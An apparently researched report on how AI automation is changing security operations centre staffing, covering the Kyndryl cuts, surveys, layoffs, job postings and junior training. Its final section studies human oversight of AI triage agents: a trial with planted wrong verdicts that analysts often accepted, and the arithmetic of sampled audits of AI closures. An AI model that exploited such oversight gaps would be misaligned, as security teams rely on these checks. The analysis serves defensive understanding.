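Most small organizations never employ enough analysts for round-the-clock coverage. The smallest team in the WA SOC guide has two full-time analysts, who can cover at most 80 of the week's 168 hours. For organizations with 50 to 200 staff, the guide suggests an outside provider, starting at A$40,000 a year for 200 hours of work.

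### Half the team at Kyndryl

Holmes (2025), in *IT Giant Cuts Half of Its Security Incident Response Team*, a report for the technology news site The Information, described the effects of automation at Kyndryl, an IT infrastructure company with 70,000 employees. Over the previous year, Kyndryl had been using software from Palo Alto Networks to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems. If the software finds evidence of malware on a laptop, it disconnects the laptop until a person can look at it. If a scan finds nothing, the software may close the ticket itself.

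Scott Owenby, who oversees Kyndryl's internal cybersecurity, said the number of incidents analysts must respond to had fallen by 90%, to 400 a day. The team had shrunk from 80 people to fewer than 40, and most of those who left were entry-level analysts.

By these numbers, the team once handled about 4,000 incidents a day, or 50 per analyst. With just under 40 people and 400 incidents a day, each analyst now handles about 10. The load per analyst fell by about 80%, although software was supposed to make each analyst more productive. If Kyndryl had cut the team in proportion to incidents, it would have kept eight people, too few to staff two positions around the clock.

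The old figure of 50 incidents per analyst per day probably overstates the work people did. At 3.2 productive hours a day, 80 analysts have 256 hours, which allows less than four minutes per incident. Yet Owenby also said that the software had cut the time a person spends on an incident "from hours to minutes." If all 4,000 incidents had taken even one hour each, Kyndryl would have needed about 1,250 analysts. So analysts must have only glanced at most incidents or closed them in batches, and spent most of their time on a small minority. Software that removes 3,600 of the quickly handled incidents removes far less than 90% of the work.

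The average also combines analysts who did different work. Suppose 30 of the 80 were senior analysts who investigated larger incidents, and all of them stayed. The entry-level group would then have fallen from 50 people to fewer than ten, a cut of more than 80%, which is much closer to the fall in incidents. Kyndryl may also have deliberately kept spare capacity, since Owenby said only that his team was "starting to trust" the software with scans and isolation. The minimum staffing for round-the-clock coverage explains little by itself, because nearly 40 people can keep about seven seats filled at all times.

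The savings are easier to believe. Owenby estimated that Kyndryl spent around $600,000 on the software in a year, with a discount for bundling it with other products, and said the job cuts saved far more. Casoria and colleagues put the full cost of a tier 1 analyst in the US at $59 an hour, or roughly $124,000 a year. At that rate, 40 jobs cost about $5 million a year, and cutting five would cover the cost of the software. Kyndryl's saving could be smaller if many of the analysts worked in countries with lower pay. The $5 million figure also leaves out the cost of retraining the people who stayed, which Owenby called "a bit scarier."

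Owenby added that a company with a ten-person SOC would pay more for the product than it saved. This fits the coverage floor, since the company would have to cut five people to recover $600,000, leaving one analyst on duty at a time. A small SOC would presumably pay less for the software, though, so the break-even point may be lower.

All of these figures come from Owenby. Palo Alto Networks lists his employer, Kyndryl, as a partner that sells security operations services built on its software, so Kyndryl has an interest in the product's success.

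### Other uses for the saved time

Saving analyst time doesn't necessarily lead to job cuts. In figures from SANS, 49% of organizations reported less manual analysis, but only 16% reported fewer staff. The rest of the saved time may go to work that nobody had time for, or automation may reduce spending outside the SOC's headcount.

Automation can save far fewer jobs if a SOC used to leave many alerts unread. The calculation that gave 104 analysts assumed that people investigate every alert, but few SOCs do. If the invented SOC had investigated only 37% of its alerts, the share in the Crogl survey mentioned earlier, it would have employed about 39 analysts. Automation that covers all 1,000 alerts and needs 26 analysts would then save 13 jobs instead of 78. Analysts or software would also look at the 630 alerts that the SOC used to ignore. In Kohgadai's survey, 60% of respondents said that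 an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, for instance because it put customer data at risk.

The number of alerts may also rise. Forty percent of the same respondents had turned off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. A SOC with spare capacity can turn such rules back on, which improves security but raises the number of alerts above the thousand a day in the formula.

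Some of the staffing reduction happens at outside providers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that SOCs most often outsource, frequently to cover nights and weekends or to do the first check of each alert. Software now does much the same work, and 20% of Kohgadai's respondents gave replacing an outside provider as a reason to adopt AI. When a client ends such a contract, its own headcount stays the same and the provider loses the work. The client also loses the provider's night staff, so it has to trust the software with those hours or hire people to cover them.

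Engineering also takes time, because somebody has to write detection rules, maintain the lists of harmless addresses and connect the software to the company's other systems. Even in the WA SOC's small outsourced package, 80 of the 200 hours go to detection engineering. Companies that build their own AI tools may spend many more hours than that and get little for it. Among the AI users in Kohgadai's survey, 72% had tried to build their own, and 46% of those had since abandoned the tool, replaced it with a commercial one or never got it into production. Analysts' freed time also often goes to threat hunting, which is usually a tier 3 job. If the invented SOC kept 40 analysts instead of 26, the extra 14 would have about 45 hours a day for this kind of work.

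Automation often saves money by leaving posts unfilled rather than by cutting jobs. The security executives Crowley surveyed named people as the main limit on funding their priorities, citing headcount caps, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff. He observes that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new posts. A manager who can't get permission to hire may still be able to buy software.

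Patricia Titus, field CISO at the email security company Abnormal AI, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* (2026) that her team no longer needed to hire five full-time tier 1 analysts after deploying Abnormal AI's software. The existing staff moved to harder investigations, and university interns took over the remaining tier 1 work. Titus works for the vendor, so the example is also an advertisement. It is still useful because five entry-level jobs were never created, which a count of layoffs would miss.

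Titus argued against eliminating tier 1 altogether, because the AI might stop working and people would then have to do its job. By the formula, if the software in the invented SOC failed for a day, the 26 analysts would have about 83 productive hours for 333 hours of casework, enough to handle a quarter of the alerts.

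## Have security teams shrunk, and which jobs have gone?

Kyndryl has given the size of its team before and after automation, but few employers say how many people handle their alerts. Official US statistics count information security analysts, a much wider group than SOC staff, so the evidence for the industry as a whole comes from surveys, layoff announcements and job advertisements. It suggests that entry-level analyst jobs have declined, though probably more through unfilled vacancies than layoffs.

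### Why the surveys disagree

In SANS's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), only 39% of organizations reported no role reductions due to AI. In an October 2026 survey by Barracuda, which sells email protection and managed security services, 56% of respondents had seen workforce reductions linked to AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*. Yet 96% of security leaders surveyed for Abnormal AI had no plans to cut SOC headcount, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption is Driving SOC Role Reallocation Without Cutting Headcount*.

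| Survey | Who answered | Question or topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, March 2026 | 947 security leaders and HR staff worldwide, 56% of them in North America | "Roles Where AI Is Changing Task Composition" (chart title) | 39% none; 32% SOC and security analysts |
| Barracuda, October 2026 | 2,000 respondents | "Has your security head count been impacted at all by AI?" | 56% had reductions |
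| Abnormal AI, July 22 (no year given) | 491 security professionals, 65% of them leaders | Plans for SOC headcount as AI use grows | 96% of leaders planned no cuts |

A "reduction" need not be a layoff. When SANS presented its results in San Francisco, the speakers said the figure could also include hiring freezes and the "compression" or "reconstitution" of roles, according to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026). The chart's title is broad enough to include an analyst who does different work in the same job. The earlier figure of 16% with fewer staff (18% in the accompanying chart) comes from a separate SANS question about the main effects of AI. Respondents could choose at most three, so some that had cut staff may not have selected that effect. The true share of organizations with fewer people because of AI is therefore between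 16% and 61%, and probably closer to 16%, since a manager who had lost staff would be likely to mention it.

The SANS chart's subtitle limits it to organizations that reported role changes, but 39% of the organizations in the chart reported none. If SANS calculated the 32% for SOC and security analysts from everyone who answered, nearly a third of organizations had cut or changed those jobs. If it left out the 39%, about 20% of all organizations had.

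Barracuda's wording, "impacted at all," is so broad that a manager who had left one vacancy open because of a new tool could reasonably say yes.

Abnormal AI asked about plans, whereas SANS and Barracuda asked about what had already happened. A SOC manager can truthfully report no plan to cut staff and still end up with fewer people if an executive freezes hiring or analysts leave. Also, 44% of the leaders Abnormal AI surveyed were planning to move tier 1 analysts into tier 2 and tier 3 roles. If nobody refills the tier 1 posts, the entry-level jobs disappear while the headcount stays the same. These leaders may also have answered a year or more before the other respondents.

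All three sponsors have something to sell and chose their own questions, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. SOC managers will more readily buy software that doesn't threaten their own teams, so the 96% figure helps Abnormal AI even if every leader answered honestly. SANS sells training and certificates, and its main conclusion is that teams lack skills more than they lack people.

Practitioners are gloomier than their managers. CyberEdge Group (2026) found that 80% of security professionals expect AI to greatly reduce the number of people their current roles require, and 46% of those, or about 37% of all respondents, expect it within two years.

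Which jobs have gone is less clear. SANS lists SOC and security analysts first (32%), then threat intelligence analysts (26%), incident responders (22%) and developers (19%), and calls the first three entry-level positions. But SANS put SOC analysts of every tier into one category, and incident responders often have years of experience. Barracuda's respondents divided their reductions evenly between entry-level and higher-level roles. The evidence that juniors have lost the most comes partly from companies like Kyndryl, where most of the people who left were entry-level analysts, and partly from opinion. In a May 2026 survey by ISC2 (2026), a nonprofit that certifies security professionals, 56% of 856 people who use AI at work said it had reduced the need for entry-level roles. But 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9% must have said both.

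### Layoffs at four companies

Several companies that sell security products have mentioned AI when announcing layoffs, but none said that software had replaced a specific number of SOC analysts.

| Company | Date | Jobs cut | Stated reason | SOC analysts among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | May 2025 | About 500, or 5% of staff | AI reduces the need to hire | Not disclosed |
| Deepwatch | November 2025 | 60 to 80 of about 250 | To speed up investment in AI and automation | Not disclosed, but likely |
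| Cloudflare | May 2026 | About 1,100, or 20% of staff | To reorganize around AI agents | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft's security division | February to July 2026 | Hundreds of about 10,000, including at least nine vice presidents | To prepare for AI-powered attacks | Not disclosed |

CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told employees that AI "flattens our hiring curve," meaning the company could grow without adding as many people. That is a reason to hire fewer people in future, but it explains less well why the company cut 500 existing employees.

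Deepwatch is the most relevant case because it monitors clients' systems, and SOC analysts make up much of the staff at such companies. Cawley (2025), in *Cybersecurity Firm Deepwatch Fires One Third of Workforce for AI*, reports that its chief executive, John DiLullo, said the company was "aligning our organization to accelerate our significant investments in AI and automation." The company cut between 24% and 32% of its staff, less than the one third in the headline. One employee who kept their job told TechCrunch that the AI plans sounded "like bullshit."

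Cloudflare runs a network that speeds up and protects websites. TechTarget's *Cloudflare's AI pivot* (2026) reports that the company announced the cuts shortly after reporting 34% revenue growth, and told staff they were not meant to cut costs. The company described using AI agents in engineering, HR, marketing and finance, but did not mention its own SOC.

At Microsoft, the cuts began with senior executives. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business, citing The Information, reported that Hayete Gallot, who took over the security division in February, had dismissed at least nine corporate vice presidents by July. Gallot enlarged the teams that develop AI security products and shrank the traditional units. Most of the dismissed executives presumably worked on building or selling security software, since that is what the division does. Vice presidents do not triage alerts, so their dismissals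 are weak evidence of how far software can replace the people who do.

### AI as an excuse

Executives have a reason to blame job cuts on AI. Investors worry when a company cuts jobs because of weak sales, but may be pleased if it credits the cuts to better software, especially software it sells. Eugene Spafford, a computer security researcher at Purdue University, makes a version of this charge in *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a post on the blog of CERIAS, the university's security research center. He cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which observed that companies often attributed ordinary cost-cutting to AI.

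A company whose software has taken over work should be able to say how much. Kyndryl could, because it counted the incidents that still reached its analysts. Cloudflare said its use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months, but that figure measures how much its employees use the software, not whose work it does. Cloudflare's revenue was strong, so falling sales were not the reason for the layoffs, though a growing company may still want to spend less on wages.

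AI can also lead to job losses without doing the work of the people who lose their jobs, because a company that spends more on software and computing has less left for salaries. DiLullo's statement fits this explanation at least as well as it fits replacement. When analysts lose their jobs this way, someone still has to review the alerts.

Survey evidence from before 2026 suggests that security staffing cuts were mostly due to money. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), the latest edition of its workforce study, surveyed 16,029 people. Over the previous year, 39% had seen hiring freezes at their organizations, 36% budget cuts and 24% security layoffs, compared with 25% for layoffs a year earlier. ISC2 attributes the cuts to economic pressure, and 33% of respondents said their organizations lacked the budget to staff their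 teams adequately. Only 28% had integrated AI security tools, according to Verdict's *Filling in the cybersecurity resource gap with AI*. Layoffs did not rise as more companies adopted AI, as would have been expected if AI were the main cause. But ISC2 collected these answers in 2025, before many SOCs had deployed agents, so they can't show what happened in 2026.

Security layoffs were more common at large organizations, affecting 32% of those with 10,000 or more employees and 17% of those with fewer than 100. One would expect this difference whether the cause was automation or ordinary budget cuts, since a small SOC that needs ten people to cover its shifts has nobody to spare.

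Budgets have not clearly recovered since. ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* reports that more than half of the European respondents to this year's survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, expected no increase in their security budget over the next 12 months. If a SOC's budget stays flat while wages rise, it will lose posts whether or not it buys an AI agent.

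Spafford's main objection is that the cuts don't save what employers expect. He calls them a patch instead of a fix because they postpone a cost without removing it. His best evidence is a Careerminds survey of 600 HR professionals who had carried out layoffs in the previous year. Two-thirds of the employers that cut jobs because of AI were already rehiring for the same roles, and more than half did so within six months. Of those rehiring, about 31% spent more on bringing the roles back than the cuts had saved, and another 42% broke even. Spafford also cites Orgvue, which found that 23% of companies that made layoffs had relied on general assumptions about AI without analyzing what the employees did.

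These surveys cover every kind of job, and Careerminds sells services for laid-off workers, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to SOCs. Spafford argues that an analyst who can tell a real intrusion from a storm of alerts has the kind of judgment that Ford had to regain by bringing in about 350 veteran engineers. Ford kept its automated design and quality systems but added people who could tell when those systems were wrong. The comparison is fair for senior analysts but weaker for Kyndryl's tier 1 analysts, who can have had only a few minutes for most incidents. At the US wage used earlier, Kyndryl could rehire ten analysts and still save about $3 million a year after paying for the software. Its cuts could prove a mistake mainly if the smaller team misses an expensive attack, a risk that payroll figures don't measure.

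In ISC2's 2025 study, 72% of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach, and 76% thought organizations that suffer a breach after such cuts should be held accountable. The respondents work in security themselves, so they have an interest in opposing cuts.

### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements are a useful second source because an employer that quietly stops hiring also stops advertising. CyberSN, a staffing firm, counts US security job postings from January to September each year. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reports 235,786 postings in 2026, down 26.4% from 320,210 in 2025. But postings were unusually high in 2025, and the 2026 count is only about 4% below the 244,911 in 2024 and about 14% below the 273,498 in 2023.

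Job postings have shifted away from the kind of roles that SOCs offer. Defense roles, which include the engineers and analysts who run and monitor security controls, fell from 47.1% of postings in 2023 to 41.5% in 2026. If these shares cover the same nine months, defense postings fell 24%, from about 129,000 to 98,000, while postings in governance, risk and compliance rose from about 26,000 to 35,000. An earlier CyberSN report found that postings for security analysts had declined steadily over three years. According to SC Media, CyberSN attributed this to automation and to companies hiring managed security providers. Outsourced work may still be done by people at the provider.

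Other parts of the same data don't fit the automation explanation well. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that postings for CISOs fell by 38.9% from 2025 and those for cybersecurity leads by 41%. Software that closes alerts can hardly explain a shortage of openings for executives. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, suspects the cause is turnover among other executives, since new chief executives and finance chiefs tend to pause security hiring. Whatever the cause, it may have held back junior hiring too. Postings stayed within 1.5% of each other across the three quarters of 2026, so the decline had at least stopped.

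New jobs have appeared, but they are a poor substitute for tier 1 jobs. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, to about 2,400, but that is only 1% of all security postings, and few people could go straight into such a job from college.

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), which uses data from the job site Indeed, reports that security postings across the G7 countries grew by 9.5% from October 2025 to March 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. The report comes from a consortium that also includes Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026). These companies sell AI, but the data do not come from their products. The increase does not contradict CyberSN's figures, because the two counts cover different countries and mostly different months.

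Postings with a senior title grew by 65.0% and those with a junior title by 5.9%, so the data show a surge in demand for senior people but no collapse in demand for juniors. In the half-year before, junior-titled postings had fallen by 0.6%. Only 0.7% of the postings had a junior title, and 6.7% had a senior one. The remaining 92.6% had neither, presumably including most ads for a plain "SOC analyst." By my arithmetic, those would have grown by 5 to 7%, about as much as the junior ones.

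There is no good official figure to check any of this against. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as quoted by the security software company Penligent, projects about 16,000 openings a year for information security analysts and employment growth of 29% from 2024 to 2034, or about 2.6% annually. But the projection covers a broad occupation, so tier 1 jobs could still fall steeply if growth in engineering and compliance jobs made up the difference. In Europe, the Linux Foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) found a net hiring effect of minus 3% for entry-level technical positions of all kinds, although 48% of organizations were short of security staff.

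Vendors often answer such worries by pointing to the shortage of security workers. In CRN's *Why Cybersecurity Jobs Are Likely To Resist AI Layoff Pressures*, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said the industry had been short of 3 million people and called the SOC analyst's future "amazing." Numbers like this are usually the number of people security professionals say their organizations need, minus the number working in the field. They don't measure funded vacancies. If a SOC manager wants 20 analysts but has the budget for ten, the other ten count toward the shortage even though those jobs aren't on offer. ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the shortage in 2025 because its respondents had come to see missing skills as the bigger problem.

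Kyndryl, which uses Palo Alto Networks' software, cut its team by half, although Arora's colleague Gonen Fink told CRN that customers never ask for a tool to replace half of their people.

### How juniors became seniors

Triage also trained new analysts. An analyst who has dismissed several hundred impossible-travel alerts knows what a phone on a foreign network looks like, and is more likely to notice the one sign-in that doesn't fit. Senior analysts draw on this experience when they investigate an intrusion or decide whether to believe a report. If software closes the routine alerts, new analysts won't have this experience when they have to judge an unusual one.

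SANS calls the damage to this route an emerging hypothesis, and its recruitment figures are consistent with that hypothesis. Experts with 15 or more years of experience were the hardest level to recruit for 27% of organizations, senior staff for 22%, mid-level staff for 23% and entry-level staff for only 4%. More than half of respondents said senior and expert posts take six months or longer to fill.

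To see how the shortage could grow, suppose a SOC has ten senior analysts who stay five years on average, so it needs two new ones a year. If half of its tier 1 analysts are ready for promotion after three years and the other half leave, it must hire four beginners a year, which means 12 tier 1 posts. If automation cuts those posts to three, the SOC hires one beginner a year and produces one senior analyst every two years, a quarter of what it needs. If it makes the cut by not replacing people who leave, its managers may not notice the shortfall for a few years, because beginners hired before the cut are still being promoted.

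The SOC can hire senior analysts from other companies instead, as long as those companies keep training them. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS, fears that they won't. "We all end up pointing at everyone else," he said in SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). Lyne also thinks that talk of AI taking jobs could itself do harm, if it persuades beginners to choose another field before the jobs have gone.

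D'Hoinne and Shoard, analysts at the research and advisory firm Gartner, predict in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* that by 2028 a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year. As in the example, they reason that fewer entry-level jobs will leave fewer people with experience, so searches will take longer. They give no calculation, so the "one-third" is best read as an informed guess. They also don't discuss how the prediction could fail if software takes over part of the senior work too, as many practitioners expect. Employers may then abolish the posts they can't fill, and those posts would no longer count as vacancies.

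It is also unclear how well the old apprenticeship trained junior analysts. The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, which doesn't develop judgment. In Abnormal AI's survey, 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were holding back their careers. Juniors might learn more than they did from the old queue if software did the lookups and left them to judge each alert. If the software also closes the alerts, they lose the practice in judgment that trained their predecessors.

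### Learning by checking the software

Vendors reply that juniors can learn by reviewing the software's work. Cisco and its partners advise employers to make junior staff the "primary auditors" of AI-generated work and to have them complete basic tasks by hand in regular rotations. They compare this to airline pilots rehearsing engine failures in simulators so that automation doesn't erode their skills. Dov Yoran of the startup Command Zero, which sells an AI investigation tool, told CRN that companies will keep tier 1 analysts because they would otherwise have no source of tier 2 and tier 3 analysts. He expects any slowdown in hiring to be temporary.

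Auditing requires the skill it is supposed to teach, so a beginner can approve 200 correct closures in a row without learning to investigate. Cisco's report acknowledges that nobody can check a machine's reasoning about a packet capture (a recording of network traffic) without being able to read one. Ian Molloy, who heads a security research department at IBM, warns in the same report that someone without expertise may trust an agent and keep approving its recommendations.

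Some evidence from outside security is more encouraging. Cisco cites an experiment by Lira and colleagues, *Coach not crutch* (2025), in which people who practiced writing with AI made less effort and still did better in later tests without it. Security teams can reasonably hope for similar gains in handling alerts if the software explains its decisions well. But a triage analyst who wrongly approves closing an alert usually never finds out, whereas a writer can tell whether a sentence is clear by reading it.

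Auditing also provides few jobs. In the hypothetical SOC of the previous section, rechecking a sample of closed alerts took two or three people, while automation had removed 78 posts. The SOC could recheck more alerts, but if it rechecked all of them it would save much less on analysts.

The manual rotations are the more promising half of the advice, and they need not cost much. If each junior spent an hour a day on alerts that the software had already closed, without seeing its verdict, they would review three or four alerts a day at about 17 minutes each. At $59 an hour, this would cost around $13,000 per analyst per year. Besides training juniors, it would give the company verdicts that are independent of the software's, unlike those of an analyst who has read its draft first, so disagreements could point to missed attacks. D'Hoinne and Shoard also recommend regular manual verification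 as part of training.

Some employers are investing in beginners again. According to Spafford, IBM plans to triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, after realizing that automating much of its HR work had removed the jobs in which juniors learned. Its head of HR said that without new hires "the well simply dries up." IBM is large enough to keep many of the people it trains. A ten-person SOC whose analysts leave after three to five years would pay to train them, but their next employers would get much of the benefit.

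## Can the remaining staff still oversee the system?

Analysts who remain after automation have to notice when the software is wrong and do its work when it fails. In the most relevant experiment so far, professional analysts who could see an AI agent's verdicts caught far fewer of the threats it had been deliberately made to miss than analysts who worked without it. There is less evidence on how well people take over from failed software, and most of it comes from other industries, but it is also discouraging.

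### Planted mistakes in a phishing queue

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into giving up a password or opening malware. Employees report suspicious emails to the SOC, where analysts sort the reports, most of which are harmless. Microsoft has built an AI agent to do this sorting. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested it with 167 security analysts from outside the company in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

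Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or harmless, using screenshots, text files and attachments that were safe to open. The control group of 52 got the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short written reason for each email, and the emails it had flagged as malicious came first. The "blind" group of 59 got the emails in that same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know that software had sorted them.

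The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see whether analysts would catch them. For a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and attached the reason the agent had given for a harmless Microsoft 365 email. Every queue contained one malicious email labeled harmless, one harmless email labeled malicious, and 23 emails with correct verdicts. Bono told the aware group that about 95% of the agent's harmless verdicts were right. They each saw 20 such verdicts, so they should have expected one to be wrong.

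| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly with the agent | Judged correctly by the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54% | 83% |

In the last row, 46% of the aware group (about 26 of 56 people) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (about nine of 52). The gap is too large to attribute to chance.

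The aware analysts told attacks from harmless mail nearly as well as the control group did. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze such judgments, separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they give one answer. On the emails that the agent called harmless, the usual measure of discrimination was about 1.2 for the aware group and 1.3 for the control group, where zero means guessing. But aware analysts who saw a harmless verdict wanted more evidence before they called the email malicious, so they were right more often about harmless emails and wrong more often about the one attack. This was partly sensible, since they knew the agent was usually right.

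The analysts' pay also encouraged them to agree with the agent. They earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one, and were paid for both points and speed. Someone who copied all 25 of the agent's verdicts would have scored 35 out of 40 in a few minutes, while the control group averaged about 29. A SOC that measures its analysts by tickets closed per hour gives them a similar reason to agree with the software.

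Bono also reports that analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping" the agent's malicious verdicts, and bases this on the two groups doing about equally well on the planted false alarm. With so few people, the trial could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. More than half of the aware group confirmed the false alarm, which does not suggest effective checking.

Microsoft's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. Bono calculated this figure by assuming that analysts reviewed only the flagged emails and the agent closed the rest by itself, as Microsoft's product does. In the trial, they went through all 25 emails. About one email in 8.5 is malicious in the set of 93, so an analyst who opened only the emails flagged by a perfect agent would find 8.5 times as many attacks per email opened as one who opened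 every email, without being any better at the job. The gain per minute is smaller mainly because the aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email.

Bono compared the aware and blind groups and attributed about 83% of the gain to not reviewing emails the agent called harmless, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. A less favorable calculation assumed that 20% of emails were malicious and that the agent was wrong as often as in the planted queues. Under those assumptions, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

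### Is it worth reviewing what the agent closed?

Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close the emails it labels harmless, because analysts who review them tend to agree with it. But the analysts still caught 54% of the planted attacks, which is a substantial benefit by the trial's own figures.

The planted queues implied that the agent misses one malicious email in five, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If analysts see only the flagged emails, they identify 88% of the 80% that the agent catches, or about 70% of all malicious emails. If they also review the emails the agent called harmless, they find 54% of the remaining 20%, bringing the total to about 81%.

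If employees report 1,000 emails and 118 are malicious, as in Microsoft's set, an agent that misses a fifth of the attacks will call about 880 emails harmless, including 24 attacks. Reviewing those 880 at the aware group's pace of 1.8 minutes per email takes 26 hours. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but two seconds is too short to open a folder of evidence and reach a verdict, so this estimate uses minutes.) The analysts catch 13 of the 24 attacks but also mark about 120 harmless emails as malicious. If a colleague needs ten minutes to correct each of those, the review costs about $2,700 at the $59 an hour used earlier, or $215 per attack caught. The review is worth that even if only one missed phishing email in 10,000 leads to a $4.88 million breach, because each miss then costs $488 on average.

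Bono's advice is more convincing when the agent misses fewer attacks. If the agent missed 1% of malicious emails, the same work would cost about $4,300 per attack caught, and a company might reasonably skip it. The decision therefore depends on the miss rate, which buyers seldom know. IDC (2026), a market research firm, points out that vendors measure the accuracy of their triage agents against their own labeled data, and that no independent party checks the result.

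The 54% may also be too high for everyday work. The planted attacks were emails that the agent had recognized, and emails that fool the agent could be harder for people too. Also, one in 20 of the "harmless" verdicts in the queue was wrong. Analysts who see only one wrong closure in several thousand will probably look less carefully.

The trial lasted about 50 minutes per person, with a tool that was new to the participants, so it can't show what habits form over months. It tested one task, in which someone had already gathered the evidence, whereas a triage analyst has to look things up in several systems. Some of the gap between the groups could come from the order of the emails, because the planted attack was always among the last 20 in the aware group's queue but could appear anywhere in the control group's. The blind group's results could settle this, but Bono's table of miss rates omits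 that group. Microsoft was testing its own product, but it published the unfavorable 46% figure, which suggests it wasn't reporting only good news.

### What a 5% sample finds

Reviewing every alert the software closes would use up most of the time that automation saves, so a company is more likely to review a sample. In the hypothetical SOC used earlier, software closes 900 alerts a day and analysts recheck 5% of them, or 45.

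A wrongly closed attack has a 5% chance of being sampled for review. If reviewers see the software's verdict and do as well as the aware group, they have a 54% chance of recognizing a sampled attack. The combined chance is 2.7%, so the SOC would find about three of every 100 wrongly closed attacks. Even perfect reviewers would find only about five.

If one closure in 1,000 is wrong, the software closes about 330 real attacks a year, and the SOC finds nine of them in its sample, roughly one every six weeks. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the SOC finds about one a year. A manager who sees no errors for months can't tell whether the software rarely makes mistakes or the sample is too small to catch them.

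*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the arithmetic for auditing whether an AI laboratory's staff still understand the research that its AI systems produce. If a share *f* of cases would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. Rarer failures require many more audits. If one closure in 1,000 is wrong, a SOC needs about 4,600 rechecks for the same 99% chance, assuming its reviewers catch every wrong closure they recheck. If they catch only 54%, it needs about 8,500, which takes half a year at 45 a day.

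The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in a SOC they often aren't. When an engineer exempts a whole cloud provider from a rule, the software will close every attack from that provider. If it closes 20 attacks this way, a reviewer who checks 5% of closed alerts and recognizes 54% of the attacks among them has about a 42% chance of catching at least one. The SOC can then reopen all the alerts closed for the same reason. Sampling is therefore a fair way to discover a bad rule, even though it is a poor way to catch individual attacks.

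*Comprehension Audits* suggests rechecking some cases chosen at random, so that the results can show a trend, and others chosen for signs of risk. A SOC could use half its rechecks on types of alert that the software began closing in the past month, or on alerts involving accounts with administrator rights. It would still need to choose the other half at random, because managers tend to look for risk where they already expect it.

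### Confidence and habit

Practitioners know that they may trust the software too much. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of language models: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's judgment without the necessary checks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it leads to missed attacks. One CISO said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

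The researchers had put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it seem more important. The interviewees were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and may have exaggerated how carefully they check. Even so, a few admitted that they don't always verify a model's output.

They attribute this more to people than to technology. Inexperienced analysts trust suggestions more than senior ones do. Time pressure makes the suggestion a convenient shortcut, and exhausted analysts have little energy to question it. Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right. Over time, constant use weakens analysts' ability to check independently, and growing trust becomes uncritical acceptance. In one SOC manager's prediction, people first skip a review because the tool has been working well, "and then they skip it again and again," until the model is making the decisions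 without anyone having chosen that. The manager had not seen this happen.

Participants in the phishing trial had used the agent for less than an hour, so neither habit nor months of fatigue can explain why they missed so many planted attacks. Trust in a verdict that was usually right, a plausible written reason and some time pressure were apparently enough to cause these misses. Any effect of habit would presumably add to them.

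Analysts are much more confident that they can catch AI errors than the trial results justify. Swimlane, which sells security automation, surveyed 500 security workers in the US and the UK in August and September 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain*. All worked at organizations that already used AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* reports that 92% were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation, compared with the 54% who did so in the trial.

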